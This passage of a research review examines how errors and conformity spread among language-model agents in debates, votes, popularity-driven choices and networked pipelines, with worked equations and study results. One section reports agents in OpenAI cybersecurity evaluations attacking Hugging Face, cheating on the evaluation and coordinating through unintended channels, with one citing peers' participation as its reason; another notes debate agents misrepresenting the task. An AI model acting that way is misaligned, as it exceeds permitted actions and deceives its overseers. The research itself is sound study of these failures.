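Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains why it is difficult to build a filter that blocks only harmful revisions. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so the filter has to detect whether it was. Hu used AUROC to measure how well a model's own signals, such as its stated confidence and internal activity, distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. A classifier that used the models' written reasons for revising to identify harmful revisions scored 0.46, no better than chance. In Hu's simulated groups, this difficulty in detecting right answers let an initially wrong majority become a lasting consensus.

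Working through the question before answering was the only method that improved both Resistance and Receptivity, and it did so only where the models could derive the answer. On MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, it raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. It made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA, where the models rarely reached the right answer, it raised Resistance but lowered Receptivity. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made their smaller models less open to correction. They suggest that a model's faulty reasoning stays in its context and keeps supporting its first answer.

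An agent reviewing a contract faces the same problem. If it can only compare its verdict with four others, telling it to be firm leads it to keep its mistakes as well as its correct findings. Reopening the contract's appendix gives it evidence that doesn't depend on the other reviewers.

### What debate adds to a vote

In a multi-agent debate, agents answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. They usually repeat this for several rounds before voting. Much of the benefit of debate could come from the vote alone, as Condorcet's theorem suggests.

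*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two using five agents. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for debates in which every agent saw all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

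Voting without debate did best for both models. For Qwen, most of the gap between voting and two-round debate comes from an arithmetic test on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. The two methods tied at about 73% on the other six benchmarks, though debate used more computation.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent holds a weight for every possible answer. The agent picks an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

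Suppose that all five contract reviewers start with a weight of 7 on "unsafe", the right verdict, and 3 on "safe". Each therefore says "unsafe" with probability 70%. If four of them say "unsafe" in the first round, the weights become 11 and 4, and the probability rises to 73%. If only two do, the weights become 9 and 6, and it falls to 60%. On average 3.5 of them say "unsafe", which gives 10.5 out of 15, or 70% again. In general, if an agent's weights add up to $A$, it sees $n$ answers, and every agent is right with probability $p$, the expected probability after the round is

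$$\frac{Ap + np}{A+n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Debate can move a particular group towards the right or the wrong answer, but these movements cancel out on average. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round.

The group's vote can still get worse. Before any debate, the majority of these five reviewers is right 83.7% of the time, by Condorcet's formula. After one round in this model, each reviewer is still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 82.6% of the time, because all five have updated on the same answers and are now more likely to be wrong together. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) observed this loss of independence in actual debates between language models. Debating agents were more often unanimously wrong than agents that reflected alone.

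The theorem assumes that agents only count answers, so a reviewer who quotes the appendix adds the same weight to "unsafe" as one who guessed. It also assumes that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. Several replies show how debate can do better when these assumptions fail.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents give more weight to confident answers. They prove that the chance of being right then tends to rise from round to round, as long as confident answers are more often correct. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers first had to train the agents to report their confidence accurately and to use other agents' reports. They also selected a more varied set of starting answers. Together, these changes raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,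 to 93.2%, compared with 90.8% for voting and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On the full MMLU exam, the method beat voting by only half a percentage point.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar upward drift by training each agent to criticise the debate privately before it answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with another theory, in which debate helps once the group has at least one answer that strongly fits the truth. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that the proof assumes a fixed list of possible answers, so it may not apply to creative writing. Choi and colleagues did test one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and found little change from round to round.

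Whether an agent gives up a correct answer can also depend on its instructions. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of different models look for errors in other models' work. Agents told to win made overconfident claims and misrepresented the task. When agents aimed for consensus, a strong agent would often abandon a correct judgment to agree with a weaker partner, and the pair performed close to the average of its two members. Asking both agents to supply missing evidence and concede good points worked better than either approach.

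Choi and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy debate loses when agents change right answers to wrong ones. They used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, which nobody could do in practice. Agents had often given up right answers, so freezing them raised Qwen's average accuracy in two-round debates from 73% to 82%, well above the 77% for voting.

### Two tests of trust

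Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments in which agents had to decide whom to believe. The right response to a lone dissenter was different in each.

In the lying-informant test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could detect the liar by comparing them for contradictions. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models on the route decisions fell to 62%, while that of its newer Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

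The other test used a "hidden profile", a design psychologists developed for human groups. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. To succeed, agents had to recognise that their private information mattered and share it, and the others had to give it enough weight. Mythos 5 groups chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

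Making agents more sceptical of a report that contradicts the others would help with the lying scout, but it would make the hidden-profile groups worse because they would be quicker to dismiss the one member with the decisive fact. Making agents more trusting would have the opposite effect. Anthropic concludes that no single level of scepticism can fix both problems.

An agent that only counts opinions can't tell the two situations apart, because both have several agents on one side and one on the other. The honest scouts have each observed part of the world, so their agreement is real confirmation. In the hidden-profile discussion, three agents may be repeating the same shared facts, which are one body of evidence however many agents cite them. An agent that considers the evidence behind each claim and remembers who has been wrong before can be sceptical in the first case and open in the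 second. Mythos 5's high scores on both tests suggest that a more capable model can do some of this without help.

### When peers' conduct becomes a reason

Agents can also take cues from one another about what to do. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers gave a talk about an incident in which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. Will Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents coordinated through channels OpenAI had not intended. In its written reasoning, one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

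Anderson believes the group made individual agents' misconduct worse, but cautions that it is unclear by how much. The agents probably found their peers' messages only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation, and their peers' behaviour may have given them an excuse for something they were already doing. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

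The agent's own explanation isn't conclusive, since a model's stated reasons can fail to explain its behaviour accurately, as Hu found with much smaller models. OpenAI suspects that training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed by making them more willing to defer to other agents. To measure the peers' influence, researchers would have to run the same agents with and without access to one another's messages and compare how often they continued.

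## How visible popularity turns small early leads into lasting errors

In most experiments on peer disagreement, researchers wrote the peers' answers, so an agent that gave in to them had no effect on what anyone else saw. In working systems, agents often produce the social signal themselves. Each choice adds to an option's count, which the next agent sees before choosing, so a lead that began by chance can grow.

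Suppose the contract reviewers share a board that shows how many agents have marked each clause as important. Each reviewer has time to read only four clauses and can mark only the clauses it opens. If the first few reviewers happen to mark the payment terms, later reviewers are more likely to open those terms. The appendix with the 180-day notice period may stay at zero marks because nobody has opened it, and later reviewers are then less likely to open it because it has no marks.

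A simple calculation shows how much the first choice can matter. Suppose two equally good options start with one point each. Each new agent picks an option with probability equal to that option's share of the points, and the pick adds a point to it. The first agent is equally likely to pick either option, but the one it picks has a 75% chance of being ahead in the long run. If agents could not see the points and chose by coin toss, each option would end up with about half the points. Agents in this model don't reason about what earlier agents knew, unlike those in an information cascade.

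### The Music Lab, with people and with language models

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this loop on people in an online experiment called the Music Lab. They divided participants among nine separate "worlds", each offering the same 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to the songs and download the ones they liked. In eight of the worlds they also saw download counts, which had started at zero, while in the ninth they couldn't see what others had downloaded. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the worlds with counts, especially in a second experiment that listed the songs by popularity.

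Hashemi and colleagues adapted the design for language-model agents. They generated 48 new songs, so no model could have learned from its training data which were popular, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. The agent saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn.

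The researchers created 17 worlds for each model:

| Condition | Worlds | Agents per world | What each agent saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, without counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles with counts, most recommended first |

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across the 13 models. The independent world shows which songs a model's agents favour when they know nothing about one another's choices. The eight copies of each influence condition show whether the same songs win when the process restarts from zero.

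### How far the agents drifted

Let $p_w(i)$ be song $i$'s share of all the recommendations in world $w$. Divergence measures how far these shares moved from those in the independent world:

$$D_w = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

Divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match. It rises when recommendations concentrate on songs that few agents recommended independently. The researchers add half a recommendation to every song before calculating divergence, so that a song with none in the independent world doesn't make the formula divide by zero.

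Unpredictability measures how much the eight worlds in a condition differ from one another. It is the average difference in a song's share over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs:

$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|p_j(i)-p_k(i)\right|$$

If the same weak song became a hit in every world, divergence would be high but unpredictability would be low. High unpredictability means the winners depend on each world's history.

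All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. Their average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points (an unpredictability of 0.024), compared with 0.3 points among agents that saw no counts. The average song received only 2.1% of the recommendations.

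The first 30 agents often determined which songs became popular. With Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, their choices under strong influence had a correlation of 0.998 with the shares among the remaining 690 agents. The songs' shares in the independent world had a correlation of only 0.118 with the results. For GPT-5 the two figures were 0.889 and 0.815, so its early leaders were probably songs that its agents tended to like anyway. In the Music Lab's first experiment, which did not rank the songs, people who saw counts depended much less on early choices. The first 30 participants' choices had a correlation of 0.316 with later ones, while the songs' independent appeal had a correlation of 0.740 with the results.

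Limited attention accounts for part of the effect. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Similarly, reviewers with time to open more clauses would be more likely to find the appendix.

Hansen and Lee's trading agents mostly ignored the crowd, and they had exact information about how reliable their own signal was. An agent choosing which songs to read had only the titles and its persona's tastes to weigh against the popularity counts.

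The comparison with people is less exact than the ratios of nine and four make it look. People heard the songs, chose how many to sample and decided what to download, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. The agents' choices were also more concentrated than people's in the independent condition, where neither saw counts. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when every song has an equal share, averaged 0.446 for the models and 0.187 for people. Counts increased this inequality less among reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, than among people. So the models' greater divergence does not mean that popularity was always more lopsided in their worlds.

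List position also complicates the comparison between people and models under strong influence. People favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most of the models did not. Some of people's response to the ranked list may therefore have been to position rather than popularity. Hashemi and colleagues think their results are more likely to understate than overstate how much more easily popularity sways the models.

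### Whether the groups recovered

An early lead does less harm if later agents correct it. To test for this, the researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. A better match in the later half counts as self-correction.

Groups of people moved towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Their average correlation with it rose from 0.633 to 0.773 when they saw counts alone, and from 0.575 to 0.660 when the list was also in order of popularity. But among the models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and under strong influence the changes averaged close to zero.

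A change near zero matters more for models whose recommendations had drifted far from their independent choices. Gemma 3 4B's had, so a change near zero left a large distortion in place. GPT-5's stayed fairly close throughout, so it had less to correct. The experiment can't show that the models would never recover, because each world ended after 720 agents.

The experiment also can't show that the agents were wrong, because no song is the correct one to recommend. It measures how far agents move from their independent choices, which might themselves be poor. Every agent in a world ran on the same model, with only personas to vary their tastes, so the results may not carry over to groups that mix models.

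### How a slight preference becomes a large majority

The same feedback appears in simpler experiments with two options, where one equation describes it well. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 50 agents to choose between pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one randomly selected agent received a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and chose its own. Agents had no memory of earlier steps or of their own previous opinions.

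Let $m$ be option A's lead, the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B. An even split gives 0, and unanimity for A gives 1. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the agents' choices followed the same S-shaped curve. Only two numbers varied, the pull of the majority, $\beta$, and the agents' own lean towards A, $h$. If every agent responds to the current lead in this way, the next lead will on average be

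$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left[\beta\,(m_t + h)\right]$$

where $\tanh$ is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

For small values, $\tanh(x)$ is almost equal to $x$, so each round multiplies a small lead by about $\beta$ and adds a small amount, $\beta h$. When $\beta$ is below 1, a chance lead shrinks each round, leaving only a modest lead from the agents' own preference. When $\beta$ is above 1, a small lead grows each round until most of the group agrees.

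For example, suppose each agent chooses A 53.7% of the time when the others are evenly split. If $\beta = 0.5$, the group settles at about 57% for A. If $\beta = 1.5$, it settles at about 94%. The agents have the same slight preference in both cases, so testing them on an even split would not distinguish the two groups.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applies this equation to debates, with conformity and randomness as separate quantities. More conformity moves a group towards the tipping point, and more randomness moves it away. Real debates usually involve three to ten agents, and in groups that small the change is gradual rather than sudden. Mixing different kinds of agents makes it even more gradual.

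Okawa varied sampling temperature, which determines how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. In one test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios. In another, six identical agents judged which of two AI-written answers was better. At a temperature of 0.1, an initial bias became a consensus within one or two rounds. The portfolios became concentrated in US shares, and agents running on GPT-3.5 favoured answers that GPT-3.5 had written. Debates at 0.8 were less sensitive to the initial bias.

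At low temperatures, the portfolios also earned lower returns, and the judges agreed less often with human ratings. Because the judgments could be checked against outside ratings, the judging result is better evidence than the song experiment that amplification can produce errors as well as unusual preferences.

But raising the temperature may not work elsewhere. De Marzo and colleagues found almost the same values of $\beta$ and $h$ at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature of their non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, average divergence rose only slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. Sampling temperature is therefore at best a rough proxy for the randomness in the equation.

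### When a majority can last against its members' preferences

Above the tipping point, a group can have two stable outcomes, and its starting split determines which one it reaches. The group with $\beta = 1.5$ moves from an even split to 94% for A. But if 60% of its agents start with B, the majority's pull outweighs the agents' slight preference for A, and the group settles at about 91% for B. The outcome switches from A to B when the starting share for B passes roughly 58%.

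This can happen only if the agents' own preference is weak enough. A majority for the less preferred option can last when $\beta > 1$ and the size of $h$ is below

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

where $\operatorname{artanh}$ is the inverse of $\tanh$. At $\beta = 1.5$ the limit is about 0.14, and in the example $h$ is 0.05. With $h$ above the limit, the group would return to A from any starting point.

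De Marzo and colleagues observed both patterns. When Gemma 3 27B groups started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved to "gender self-identification". When 70% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", some runs ended on each opinion, and when 90% did, nearly all runs ended on "biological sex classification". On energy, Gemma groups returned to "renewable energy" however few agents started with it. Llama 3.1 8B groups also returned to their usual choice on the gender question.

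More than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B fell in the range where a majority could last even though the agents preferred the other opinion, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. When the researchers started groups with a 95% majority for the less preferred opinion, the formula correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered. Rewording the prompt kept the S-shaped curve but moved some pairs across the boundary, so a question that is safe with one set of instructions may not be safe with another.

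De Marzo and colleagues call the lasting majorities "misaligned", meaning only that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start. Many of the opinion pairs are political disputes, and a few are matters of taste, such as cats or dogs.

Temporary pressure can permanently change a group's opinion. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 and later removed them. The original 50 kept the new opinion, although none of them remembered the added agents. On the topic of energy, even 225 such agents failed to change the group permanently. In the most vulnerable cases, adding fewer than 10% of the group's number was enough. A few reviewers that insist the contract is safe could change a group's opinion in the same way, and removing them afterwards would not reverse the change.

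### What group size changes

Adding agents can make a group's choice more predictable without making it better. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a coordination game. Two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their last five encounters and never see a count for the whole group, so they can learn which word is popular only from their partners' choices.

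The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to output each word given each possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than they could have run directly. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of three that reached agreement chose "African" 59.9% of the time. The figure was 72.0% for groups of 10, 98.1% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. An agent that starts neutral can still respond more readily to one word once both are in its memory, and repeated encounters amplify that difference.

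Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A developer who tested the agents only individually or in pairs would have missed the reversal.

Larger groups are more predictable because chance matters less. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1.5$, the group ends up with B only if more than about 58% of the agents start there. If each agent's first answer is equally likely to be A or B, that happens 27% of the time with 11 agents, about 6% of the time with 101, and less than once in a million with 1,001. In the experiments, the group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

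A large group size doesn't protect agents that choose in sequence. Hashemi and colleagues had 720 agents in each influence world, and the winners still varied from world to world. In the word game, every agent starts without a history, and chance averages out across the whole group. When agents choose in turn and popularity counts start at zero, the early counts depend on only a few agents, however many choose later.

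Large groups can also fail to agree. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* by De Marzo and other researchers, in which agents chose between two meaningless options after seeing everyone else's choices. Consensus became extremely unlikely above an estimated group size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

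In the word game, by contrast, most groups of every size reached agreement. Flint and colleagues point out that agents in their game learn only from their own encounters, whereas the failures of very large groups occur when each agent sees the whole population. A designer can't assume that a result from one group size, or one way of sharing choices, will hold for another.

### Whether more capable models herd less

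In the song experiment, more capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's divergence with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and agentic tasks. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence (−1 would mean that higher-scoring models always diverged less than lower-scoring ones). Under weak influence it was −0.55, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Unpredictability, measured relative to each model's independent baseline, also fell as scores rose.

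General ability is hard to separate from reasoning here, because the reasoning models averaged 32.0 on the index and the others 11.4. Comparisons between models with similar scores give mixed results. Under strong influence, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 19, stayed closer to its independent choices than DeepSeek-V3.1, a non-reasoning model that scored 21. But GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model that also scored 19, moved further from its independent choices than Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 24 without reasoning.

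Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that larger models make herding worse. In their experiment, four agents took turns judging each of 5,760 invented loan applications, acting as a regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written. When the agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, they agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. With models of at least 70 billion parameters, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors.

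The order of the roles also mattered, which is stronger evidence of herding than agreement alone. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B approved between 71.5% and 93.2% of the same applications, depending on which of the 24 possible orders they used. If each agent would have reached the same verdict alone, changing the order would have made almost no difference, so later agents must often have been following earlier ones.

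The same test counts against the claim that larger models are worse. Llama 3.2 3B's approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% depending on the order, a spread of 59 percentage points, compared with about 21 points for both of the larger models. Sensitivity to order was therefore nearly two-thirds lower in the larger models, although Bajaj and colleagues write that it does not shrink as models grow.

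Two other studies give some support to their view, although they measured something different.

| Study | Models compared | Task | Measure | Result for more capable or larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | 13 models with index scores from 1 to 48 | Recommend songs after reading lyrics | Divergence from independent choices | Less herding |
| Bajaj and colleagues | One 3B model and two of 70B to 72B | Judge loan applications in turn | Agreement, error correction and effect of order | More agreement and less correction, but a smaller effect of order |
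| De Marzo and colleagues | Larger and smaller models in three families | Choose an opinion after seeing others' choices | Pull of the majority, $\beta$ | Stronger pull, but clearly so in only one family |
| *Science Advances* study, described by Öz | 10 Claude, GPT and Llama models | Choose between meaningless options | Largest group that reaches consensus | Generally larger groups |

In the last two studies, agents had nothing to examine except other agents' choices. More capable models may follow the majority more closely in that setting because they read long lists more accurately and because, with meaningless options, no answer is better than another. In the song experiment, agents could also judge the lyrics, which gave them a private signal to weigh against the counts. A more capable model could be better at using both kinds of information, in which case its behaviour would depend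 on which kind the task provides.

That explanation doesn't resolve the conflict with the loan experiment, where agents did have evidence to examine. That experiment compared only three models, none of them a reasoning model, and larger models were worse on two measures and better on the third. In Hussain and Nielbo's conformity tests, larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. The song experiment covers more models and compares each with its own independent choices, so it is stronger evidence that capable models herd less, at least when they have something to judge for themselves. To test this directly on the loan applications, researchers could have each agent decide alone, then count how often it changes its decision after reading what the others wrote.

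## How connections between agents set the speed and reach of an error

In the song and opinion experiments, every agent saw the same counts or the same list of choices. In most working systems, an agent hears from only some of the others, so a false claim has to pass from one agent to the next. How far it spreads depends on who sends messages to whom and what each recipient does with them.

### How mistakes add up along a chain

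A chain can go wrong at any step. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, and no later step repairs a mistake, the chance that the whole chain is right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If each step in a chain is 95% reliable and steps fail independently, all the steps succeed about 60% of the time in a ten-step chain and 36% of the time in a twenty-step chain. A ten-step contract review could therefore fail four times in ten, even though each step looks reliable when the developer tests it alone. At 99% reliability per step, a ten-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time.

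Repairs change this result a great deal. Suppose that each step fixes an inherited mistake one time in five and otherwise passes it on. If $e_i$ is the chance that the work is wrong after step $i$, then

$$e_{i+1} = 0.8\,e_i + 0.05\,(1-e_i)$$

With repairs, the work is right 81% of the time after ten steps, instead of 60%. Accuracy never falls below 80%, however long the chain, because repairs eventually balance new mistakes.

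*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models correct one another's mistakes. The researchers ran 500 chains on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, half with two agents and half with three. Each agent read the question and all the earlier agents' answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split each answer into single factual claims and scored the answer for hallucination from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the claims had less support. The score combined a comparison of the claims with reference facts and a language model's judgment.

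Errors shrank along these chains. In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Of the individual claims tracked from one agent to the next, the second agent in each pair corrected 35%, weakened 19%, repeated the error in 21% and made it worse in 7%. It deleted another 11%, and in about 4% of cases it damaged or removed a claim that had been right.

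Some of the improvement came from the choice of models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA 3 70B third, so a later position also meant a different model. A comparison of six orders helps to separate the effects of position and model. Three-agent chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. Even the chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored well below the roughly 0.42 that GPT-5.3 got when it went first, so the agents seem to have repaired some mistakes.

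A lower hallucination score did not mean a more accurate answer. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the main three-agent chains, which Jamshidi and colleagues attribute to agents removing valid detail as they revise. The choice of models could also explain the drop, because accuracy stayed at about 0.79 in the chains that ended with GPT-5.3. The most accurate method they tested was a single agent that looked up documents before answering. Its accuracy was 0.815, but its hallucination score of 0.352 was worse than the three-agent chains' scores.

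All of these questions were about general knowledge, so each agent could check answers against what it had learned in training. An agent that calculates the cost of leaving a contract from another agent's summary cannot check the notice period this way. If the summary gives the wrong period, the agent could have almost no chance of correcting it unless it opens the contract.

### When one error becomes many

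In a chain, an agent passes its mistake directly to only one other agent, but in other arrangements it can pass it to several at once. Suppose one of five reviewer agents wrongly reports a notice period of 30 days. Each agent that holds the false claim has one chance to pass it to each agent it is linked to. Each attempt succeeds half the time, and nobody corrects the error. The table shows how many of the five hold the claim on average.

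| Arrangement | Where the claim starts | After one round | After two rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | First reviewer | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Star | Lead agent | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Star | One worker | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Fully connected | Any reviewer | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

In the chain, a single reviewer that doesn't adopt the claim protects every agent after it. In the fully connected group, a reviewer that ignores the claim the first time will probably hear it again from another agent. In the star, the lead agent can block a worker's mistake but spreads its own to all the workers.

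A similar calculation gives a simple rule for larger groups. If each agent with the false claim reaches $k$ others that have not yet heard it, and each of those adopts it with probability $q$, then one faulty agent produces $kq$ new ones on average. The error grows at first when

$$kq > 1$$

With $k = 4$ and $q = 0.3$, each faulty agent produces 1.2 more on average, so the number of new cases grows by 20% a round. With $k = 2$ and the same $q$, it produces 0.6, and the error fades after reaching an average of 2.5 agents, including the first. A designer who can't reduce the number of links from four per agent could still stop the error from growing by lowering $q$ below 0.25.

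The rule describes averages, so a single error can still die out by chance. With $k = 4$ and $q = 0.3$, this happens about 60% of the time, so a few harmless test runs are poor evidence that a system is safe. Growth also slows in any real group, because faulty agents increasingly send the claim to agents that already hold it.

This rule treats a false claim like an infection, where one contact can be enough. *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (Duncan Watts, 2002) proposes a different model, in which an agent changes only when a large enough share of its contacts has changed. Suppose a reviewer switches to "safe" once at least 30% of the peers it hears from say so. With three peers, one wrong verdict is enough. With four, one wrong verdict is only 25%, so it takes two to switch the reviewer. The extra link therefore makes the reviewer harder to mislead, whereas it would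 make an infection spread more easily.

Language-model agents can adopt an error from a single message or only after several peers repeat it. An agent that needs a notice period for a calculation may take a wrong one from a single message, as in the infection model. An agent that has already reached its own verdict can weigh it against its peers' answers. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, agents kept some correct answers when one peer was wrong but abandoned them when four were. Adding links is therefore more dangerous when agents exchange facts they cannot check than when they compare verdicts they have each reached independently.

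### What happened when researchers planted a claim

Xie and colleagues extended the infection model to networks in which some agents have more links than others, and in which agents can later drop a false claim. As before, $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim at round $t$. They write the next round as

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-q\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

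where $\delta$ is the chance of dropping the claim in a round, and the product runs over the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that picks it up. The product is the chance that none of the senders convinces it, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does.

While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts growth when

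$$q\,\rho > \delta$$

Here $\rho$ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how fast the number of routes a message can take grows per round. Among five fully connected agents, each agent can pass a message to four others every round, so $\rho = 4$. In a star with four workers, a message goes from the lead to four workers, and then from each worker only back to the lead. The number of routes grows by a factor of 4 every two rounds, so $\rho = \sqrt{4} = 2$. In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so $\rho = 0$. If every agent has $k$ links and drops the claim after one round unless someone convinces it again, then $\rho = k$ and $\delta = 1$, and the condition reduces to the simpler rule $kq > 1$.

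The researchers fitted this model to groups of five agents. They gave one agent a random codeword and recorded which agents included it in their output over five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement.

| | One-way chain | Star | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Estimated $q$ | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Estimated $\delta$ | 0.005 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Agents with the codeword after five rounds | 92% | 100% | 98% |

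Agents in the fully connected group were the least likely to copy the codeword from any one message, but they read four messages a round. If all four contained it, an agent would copy it 84% of the time.

The growth condition misses the spread of errors in the chain. With $\rho = 0$, the condition can never hold, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The condition detects claims that circulate and build up, but not a claim that passes once down a line and convinces each agent on the way. A developer who used it as a safety test would wrongly approve any one-way chain.

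The model's close fit to the measurements is weak evidence that it describes how errors spread, because each fit had two adjustable parameters and only four data points. The codeword also had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to reject it, which probably explains why they almost never dropped it.

Another test used an actual false claim, an outdated notice that a project's data had moved to a new source. Xie and colleagues planted it in the first agent's instructions in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. By the end, all the agents in five of the frameworks and 89% in the sixth had adopted it, even though the groups included reviewers. In the chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, it went from the lead agent to all the workers at once. Where agents shared one conversation, it reached nearly all of them within about three messages.

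In the two frameworks with a star arrangement, LangGraph and CrewAI, a false claim planted in the lead agent infected the whole group. When the claim was planted in a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A lead agent can thus contain most of its workers' mistakes, but no agent is above it to contain its own.

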